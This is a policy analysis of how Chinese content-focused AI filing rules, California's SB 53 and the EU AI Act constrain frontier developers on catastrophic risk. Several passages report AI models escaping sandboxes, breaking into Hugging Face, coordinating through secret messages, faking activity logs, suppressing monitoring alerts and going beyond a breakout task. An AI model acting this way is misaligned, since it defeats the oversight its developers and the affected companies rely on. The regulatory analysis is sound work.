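None of the 31 risks is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest are the promotion of terrorism or extremism and content that endangers national security, both in the group on socialist core values. An official could perhaps fit bomb-making instructions under the catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit, or under harm to another person's health. But a company that writes its question bank from the list has no particular reason to include questions about them. The company chooses the topics of the remaining 870 questions.

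The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. It repeats the test with software, such as keyword filters and classifiers. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Another test measures refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing every question about China.

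These pass marks make sense for content but would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's 2,000-question bank includes the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism and 50 on national security, which together make up 5% of the bank. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 100 and acceptable answers to the rest would score about 95% and pass. The refusal test is stricter, but a model may still wrongly answer 5% of the questions, and the 20 required questions on terrorism make up only 4% of that bank. A regulator can tolerate an occasional biased or vulgar answer, but even one accurate set of instructions for a nerve agent may be unacceptable. A test for that danger would have a separate pass mark that allowed almost no failures.

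The standard covers more than speech. Providers must audit their code, check the model for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. They also need consent to train on personal information. These measures mostly protect the model and its users' data from attackers. None of them requires a company to test how much its model would help someone attack a power grid.

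The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did mention such dangers. It had the same 31 risks and pass marks, but a sentence in its general provisions (chapter 4) also told providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test to this sentence. Companies had to assess themselves against chapters 5 to 8, so they could complete the assessment without acting on the sentence.

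The 2025 standard has no such sentence. TC260 may have thought it unnecessary because it had by then published the first version of the Framework, which covers the same dangers at greater length. If so, catastrophic risk moved from the document companies use for filing to one that has no formal role in filing. p is high for the listed content risks because every company has to test for them and report the results. For dangerous capabilities, it depends on whether provincial officials, who can also test a model themselves, ask about them.

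The number of filings makes it unlikely that regulators ask about catastrophic risk in any depth. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, about four times as many as at the end of 2024. In September and October alone, 133 services were filed, more than two a day. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on models already filed. Officials could hardly arrange an expert biosecurity test for every new service. They could reserve such tests for the small share that can involve a new frontier model, but the standard does not set up a separate track for those services.

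### What officials have punished

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. By early September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. They targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content harmful to minors. The CAC's published examples included social media accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to pose as public figures, and platforms whose AI agents produced sexually explicit dialogue.

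These totals are a poor measure of pressure on frontier developers, because most of what they count happened on platforms and in individual accounts, and removing a post takes a platform little effort. More relevantly, the CAC said that four leading AI services, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot, had all tightened their review of training data and output and done more to label AI-generated material. It also said that app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had introduced stricter vetting and rechecked apps they already carried. The CAC has an interest in reporting success, and some of these changes might have happened anyway. Still, they are the kind of change that regulation with bite would produce, and they concern content.

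Besides speech, the campaign targeted inadequate security review, poor management of training data and services that had skipped mandatory filing, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In June the CAC added a public platform for reporting violations. A developer that skips filing therefore runs a real risk of being caught, which supports the claim that officials hold strong leverage. But once the developer files, it faces the test with 31 risks.

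A case more directly about catastrophic risk came in August 2026, when Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Framework warns of such escapes, but the CAC's reported investigation of Moonshot the following month was about user data.

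That contrast is suggestive, though officials may have raised the sandbox incident in private. They also could not have delayed the launch, because Moonshot had already released the model's weights in late July, according to a weekly industry digest, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). They could still have demanded new safeguards before the company's next model, but nothing in the reported investigation suggests that they did.

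### What the police found in filed models

China's police also supervise AI. In 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police units inspect models and services that had completed filing or registration. The bureau published its findings on 6 December, and National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) summarises them.

The inspectors found weaknesses in information security, network security and data security. The bureau blamed these on most operators still concentrating their protective resources on getting the model to "say fewer wrong things", while lacking verifiable control over what the model produced and how data moved and was used. Many companies therefore could not prove that even their content controls, their main focus, were working.

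The bureau made three recommendations:

- **Responsibility.** Filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety. A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model must complete its own registration and safety assessment.
- **Implementation.** Companies should use the security equipment they buy and follow the rules they write. The bureau called idle equipment and unused rules the most common false appearance of compliance, and warned that a rule a company cannot show it has followed may count against it in an inspection.
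- **Prevention.** Companies should recognise and block high-risk requests, check the purpose of sensitive questions and control outside data sources according to their risk. They should also fix ordinary software vulnerabilities as part of launch reviews and keep records that show where data came from and how they used it.

The critics' theory predicts the main finding. The filing test scores a model's answers, so companies spend their money on its answers. Police officers who had inspected the services reached this conclusion, so it is better evidence than an outsider's reading of the rules. The second recommendation describes apparent compliance without regulatory bite, since a company can cheaply write a safety policy and never carry it out.

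The bureau may not be a neutral judge of filing, because another agency, the CAC, runs that procedure. In *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究*, Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026), researchers at one of the ministry's institutes, complain that the police, the CAC and the industry ministry have blurred and overlapping duties in regulating AI content. They want clearer boundaries and more information sharing. This overlap gives the ministry some reason to point out what the CAC's procedure misses. But the procedure's test supports the bureau, since it does concentrate on the content models produce.

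The inspections are also evidence against a simple version of the critics' argument. A second regulator looked at filed models and told companies that managing speech was not enough. Blocking high-risk requests could mean blocking requests for malware or help with weapons, and checking the purpose of sensitive questions could catch a user who asks about pathogens in order to cause harm. Two regulators may also notice more problems than one would, unless each leaves the difficult cases to the other.

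However, the bureau mostly asked for conventional cybersecurity and data protection. Its published advice does not mention weapons, loss of control or tests of dangerous capabilities. The bureau gave no figures for models inspected or penalties imposed, so developers can tell from the inspections that the police are interested, but not how heavily they would penalize a failure.

The police also relied on existing law, inspecting companies under a ministerial order and checking whether they met security duties set by laws and regulations. If companies improve their security as a result, binding rules will be at least partly responsible. The case for the Framework depends on officials judging companies against non-binding guidance, and the inspections do not show them doing so.

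### How much of the reply is still a plan?

Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue, with some justification, that the critics are describing a system built for chatbots, and that this system is now changing. But the measures that deal most directly with loss of control are the least advanced.

| Measure | Status | What it covers beyond content |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch assessment | In use, current standard since November 2025 | Security of code, data and systems |
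| Campaign against AI misuse | Carried out in 2026 | Missing filings, weak security review |
| Police inspections | Carried out in 2026, no penalties published | Network and data security |
| Ethics review rules | In force since March 2026 | Possible outside review of some highly autonomous AI |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
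| Mandatory standard on AI agents | Project approved in July 2026 | Uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools |
| AI Law | No official draft as of August 2026 | Unknown |

The ethics review rules are the strongest counterexample, because they already have legal force. An organisation must set up an internal ethics committee, and certain projects may also need a review by outside experts, according to Legal 500. These include highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings, AI that can influence human behaviour and models with a large effect on public opinion. The first category could cover an agent that controls a power plant, but it would not obviously cover a general-purpose model that its developer is still testing, which is where much of the catastrophic risk arises. The other two are closer to the CAC's traditional concerns.

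Officials talk about loss of control more than they used to. In May, the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines for agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. At an internet security conference that summer, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said that agents had widened the danger from technical failure to decisions running out of control. Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) reports that he called for high-risk agents to be graded and managed accordingly, with clear responsibilities for their developers, deployers and operators.

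Concern about dangerous AI does not always lead to restrictions on Chinese developers. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said Mythos had made finding software flaws about a hundred times faster, and concluded that China had to build its own ability to find them with AI. His company would benefit from that, but the reasoning is common in security policy. A government that accepts it will want its developers to build dangerous cyber capabilities as well as guard against them.

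#### The planned standard for agents

The planned standard would be a much larger change. In July 2026 China's standards authority approved a project to write mandatory safety requirements for AI agents (plan number 20263116-Q-252). *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026) describes it as the world's first mandatory national standard on the subject. The project's rationale is that the risk has spread from the content AI produces to the actions it takes on its own, such as exceeding its permissions, misusing tools or departing from the user's intentions. The drafters are supposed to turn broad safety limits into requirements that officials can test, and regulators could then use the test results to decide who may enter the market.

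Such a standard could supply the specific tests that the Framework lacks. But so far it is only an approved project, and the final requirements could be weak. Yi reports that the drafters also intend to leave reasonable room for innovation. The standard is meant for products and services offered to the public, so it probably would not cover an agent that a developer uses internally to help build its next model.

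China has turned guidance into firmer rules before. TC260 issued a practice guideline on labelling AI-generated content in 2023, and a mandatory labelling standard accompanied the rules that took effect in September 2025. The filing test went from technical document to national standard in a similar time. Sheehan and Singer expected China to convert the Framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would convert its own voluntary guidance. But both precedents deal mainly with content, where regulators already knew what they wanted to check. There is no equally settled method for checking whether an agent will stay under control.

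If the agent standard becomes the main constraint, developers will be responding to a legal requirement, which complicates the claim that guidance is enough. The Framework may have shaped the standard, but guidance would then have mattered as a step towards binding law rather than as a constraint by itself.

#### The AI Law

A general AI law is further away. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the state planning agency, said China would speed up the law, according to a digest from China's national engineering research center for industrial control system security. He described this as balancing development and security, shortly after praising the progress of Chinese open models, which had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. In August Sun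 Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, which does not commit it to passing any.

Scholars have proposed laws that would deal with advanced AI more directly. One draft, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, includes a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Another, from scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, would strengthen the governance of advanced systems. Neither has legal effect. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety might allow for a later law that adopts these ideas, but it would have to guess what that law would say and when it would pass.

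#### Using the same test for other dangers

Another reply is that the existing content tests could be adapted quickly. Companies already write question banks, train classifiers and measure refusals. TC260 could add questions about pathogens, explosives and malware, and companies could include them in a monthly update. This would cost very little compared with the $100 million safety programme in the earlier example, so even a small chance of a delayed launch would justify complying. The new category would need its own pass mark, for the reason given above, but setting one is not difficult.

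Refusal tests would work reasonably well against ordinary users who ask a chatbot for dangerous help, but much less well against other catastrophic risks. A model that refuses to answer may still have the dangerous capability, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing. Loss of control is even harder to test with questions. An inspector has to give the model tools and a task and watch what it does, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Chinese regulators could therefore extend their existing tests to dangerous answers with little extra work, but they would need new methods and expertise to test for dangerous actions.

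### Penalties that nobody publishes

Chinese officials may already enforce against catastrophic risk in private. The CAC's filing notice gives the number of services the agency has accepted but omits refusals, delays and the reasons for them. If the agency had held back a model for giving too much help with biological weapons, the public record could look the same as it does now. Chinese officials often prefer a private talk to a public penalty, and they might not want to publicize that a leading Chinese model was dangerous.

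The published examples from the 2026 campaign include no sanction over weapons, cyberattacks by a model or loss of control, and neither do the police findings. This is only weak evidence that officials never impose such sanctions. It is stronger evidence that any such sanctions deter few companies, because a secret penalty can influence only the companies that hear about it. The CAC publicises content cases partly so that others will take notice. If it wanted every frontier developer to test for dangerous capabilities, it would have good reason to publicise the requirement, even if it kept the details of each case secret. But it could also tell the few companies concerned directly, and outsiders might never find out.

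The police inspections provide indirect evidence on whether officials have been pressing companies hard over catastrophic risk in private. If they had been, inspectors should have seen companies move resources towards it, but they reported that most operators were still concentrating on the content of their models' outputs. However, most operators are not frontier developers. More than a thousand services have been filed, so the bureau's statement could be true even if ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek had each built a serious programme of dangerous-capability testing at the CAC's private request. The inspections make widespread hidden enforcement unlikely, but they cannot rule out private pressure on the few leading companies that matter most for catastrophic risk.

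## What have American state laws made frontier developers do?

Chinese regulators may be pressing developers in private, where outsiders cannot see the results. California's SB 53 is easier to examine because its requirements and penalties are public. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main test came that July, when models OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

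### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute's definitions, which cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

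The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

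| Duty | Who has it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish and follow a document on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use |
| Transparency report | All, with more detail from large developers | Publish basic facts about each new model at release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
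| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Incident report | All | Tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it |
| Truthful statements | All | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower rules | All, with an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Let staff who work on these risks report serious dangers and violations without retaliation |

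If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that hides a reportable incident therefore breaks the law without risking this fine.

SB 53 does not specify how safe a model has to be or which tests it has to pass. An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". Each large developer writes its own framework and has to follow it, so the company largely decides how strict its legal duty will be. A developer that promises a particular test and skips it risks a fine, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate" testing. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and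 a justification within 30 days.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, like California's law, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's law was therefore the one publicly tested in 2026.

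### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well the models, including a powerful unreleased one, could hack. To get an accurate result, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it had confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

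The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

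OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report, published in late August, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

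In July, within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to live systems, attacking outside organisations that had no part in any test. Anthropic already knew that its models could escape from a closed environment. In April a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way to reach the wider internet.

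### Why the law did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three require serious harm.

| Kind of incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
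| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

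In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach. They argue that the fourth category applies only if several conditions all hold, and that each is open to doubt.

One condition is that the model deceived its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents' faked activity logs became public in late August and make it much easier to argue that they deceived the company. Snow had spoken more than two weeks before the logs became public.

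The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.

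They find the condition about materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of an event with 50 casualties. Still, an official who wanted a report could have made a respectable case for demanding one. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth category requires evidence of increased risk, not the harm itself.

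Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. A developer would face the same doubt in all three states about whether it must report an event, and New York's shorter deadline does not help if no report is due.

A later incident is a closer fit. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those agents were apparently doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. But the state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

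Even a mandatory report on the Hugging Face breach might have contained very little. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and an indication of whether it involved internal use. The public would have had no right to see the report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. OpenAI's voluntary public announcement probably contained more information than the report to the state would have.

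### Has the law changed what developers publish or report?

The duty to publish a framework probably changed little at first for the leading companies. The legislature found that publication was already an industry practice among major developers, although not all of them reported enough or consistently. The law may have had more effect on companies that published less, and it gave all large developers a new reason to follow their frameworks.

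SB 53 also gave developers a reason to promise less, because it made breaches more expensive and a company cannot breach a promise it has dropped. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. KQED reported this in July, when SB 53 had been in force for about half a year. Competition could easily explain the change, and some of it may have come before the law. If the law contributed, it did affect developers' behavior, but by weakening their safety commitments.

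The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk add more to what companies already did, since they give the state information about models that the public may never see. But developers have to summarise only the assessments they carry out. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward a company for assessing less unless the law also sets a minimum. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to describe how they assess internal-use risk and to follow that description, but it lets them decide how thorough the assessment should be.

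Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many reports it has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, gives no count. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. A low count of incidents would be hard to interpret, because so few events meet the definition. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

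OpenAI did change its practices after the breach. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. These steps were substantial, but by the state's account SB 53 had not applied to the breach, and the attorney general did not announce an investigation until September. The breach and the damage to OpenAI's reputation are more likely causes, perhaps along with federal pressure. Fear of a future lawsuit may also have contributed, though such a lawsuit did not need to rely on SB 53.

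### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards.

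The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which might violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. But he could have brought a case about misleading safety promises under the older laws without SB 53.

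Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of about 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's ceiling for a single violation. If it counted misled customers instead, the total could be far larger. OpenAI probably has more to fear from Bonta's other demands, which are that it give up any profits from the alleged violations and that a judge order changes in its practices. Such an order could have a lot of bite, but the case had only just begun in November.

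The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general.

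The lawsuit could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI announced the breach itself, and the state then investigated it. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and several other developers had disclosed no such events, though they may have had some. If only companies that disclose events are sued, others will learn not to disclose theirs. A broad duty to report would reduce this problem, because companies could then be penalized for staying silent too.

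### Why did OpenAI ask for a stricter law?

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had strongly opposed Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

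OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but not an agent that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI without affecting another company, although that might be a clearer warning that the developer was losing control. The proposed cybersecurity requirements might cover some of these internal cases, since OpenAI wanted them to stop models from circumventing internal security controls.

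Critics see commercial motives. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs. Kimura's argument depends on whom the new duties would cover, because duties that applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would spare most start-ups and fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals.

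Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested another motive, that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI also hoped that compatible state laws would eventually become a national standard while Congress remained deadlocked, a political goal it called "reverse federalism".

These motives do not make the proposal bad. After the breach, OpenAI was already paying for more monitoring and isolation, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra, but its competitors might have to spend much more. The amendment could therefore have substantial bite across the industry while hardly changing OpenAI's behaviour. The request also shows that OpenAI did not consider SB 53 a serious constraint on training and evaluation as it stood. OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, which left little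 time to act on it.

### A law meant to gather evidence

SB 53's defenders say it was never meant to control models directly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026) says that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise presents the law as a way to build an evidence base without freezing the technology. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for disclosure rather than approval before release, because disclosure leaves room for experiments.

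By that standard the missed breach is a serious failure. A law that sets few safety requirements has to keep lawmakers informed, and they needed to know about this breach. They learned of it because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI chose to explain it. If the models had broken into a company that failed to notice, or if OpenAI had kept quiet, SB 53 as the state reads it would not have brought the breach to lawmakers' attention.

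The law can still produce useful evidence in other ways. The state may be learning a great deal from the confidential internal-use summaries, and employees can warn the attorney general about a serious danger before any reportable incident occurs. The Carnegie report accepts that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Several of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office. They know the subject well but now work for organisations with a stake in the law.

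The annual review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, although Newsom's office defends the law as one designed to be updated. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July. The emergency office can accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's, but the statute gives it no power to widen the list of incidents, so legislators would have to amend the law to do that.

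Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting depend on how much officials could learn from an event. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. An agency could adjust the list over time and demand details. Since the initial report can be short, a wider definition of reportable events need not burden companies much. They also suggest longer deadlines for most incidents, so that staff can deal with the problem first.

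Wiener thinks California should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. He believes it would have covered the breach, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can test the claim. The audits would at least have let outsiders examine safety practices regularly, without waiting for something to go wrong.

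### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Later that year, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

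No federal statute had displaced SB 53 by late November 2026. The Trump administration was still trying to stop states from acting alone, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expected a chance for a national law in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives.

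The threat of preemption weakens SB 53 somewhat even if Congress never preempts it. A developer that sees a 40% chance that Congress will block a penalty before the state can collect it will discount the expected penalty by 40%. That would matter most for an expensive duty, such as a monitoring system that California might require later. Bonta's lawsuit may be less exposed because it relies on general laws about business practices and public nuisance, but the wording of the preemption law would determine whether those laws still applied to AI developers.

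## What has the EU AI Act made frontier developers do?

The EU AI Act's duties for frontier developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent formal demands for information to dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but had not opened a formal investigation of either company or announced a fine.

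### The duties

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have heavier duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would reach the EU threshold in less than 12 days. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from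 its scientific panel of independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert.

Article 55 sets out the extra duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice makes them more specific.

| Duty | What Article 55 requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave | Independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
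| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks | A safety framework that must cover weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Security | Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on | A statement of which attackers the defences should stop, including insiders |

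These dangers are missing from the list of 31 risks in China's filing test. But the Act sets no maximum level of risk, and the Code lets each company define what level is acceptable. The EU resembles California in this respect, although a European regulator can challenge the company's definition.

The duties also apply to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there under Article 54. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes a frontier model's weights for European users may therefore have a binding duty in Europe to assess catastrophic risk, while China's filing rules probably do not cover weights offered for download.

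### How a voluntary code gains force

The Code is as voluntary as China's Framework, but a company that ignores it still has to comply with the Act. Article 55 lets developers rely on the Code to show compliance. Those that do not must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties, which creates extra work. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that companies that do not follow the Code may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

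Most leading Western developers signed the Code of Practice. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Under the safety chapter, signatories must write a safety framework before they release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The framework must state what triggers an evaluation, how the company will reduce each kind of risk and who is responsible. Signatories must update it when the model, or the world around it, changes significantly. They must also send the AI Office the framework and a report on each new model, so officials can check a company against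 these documents.

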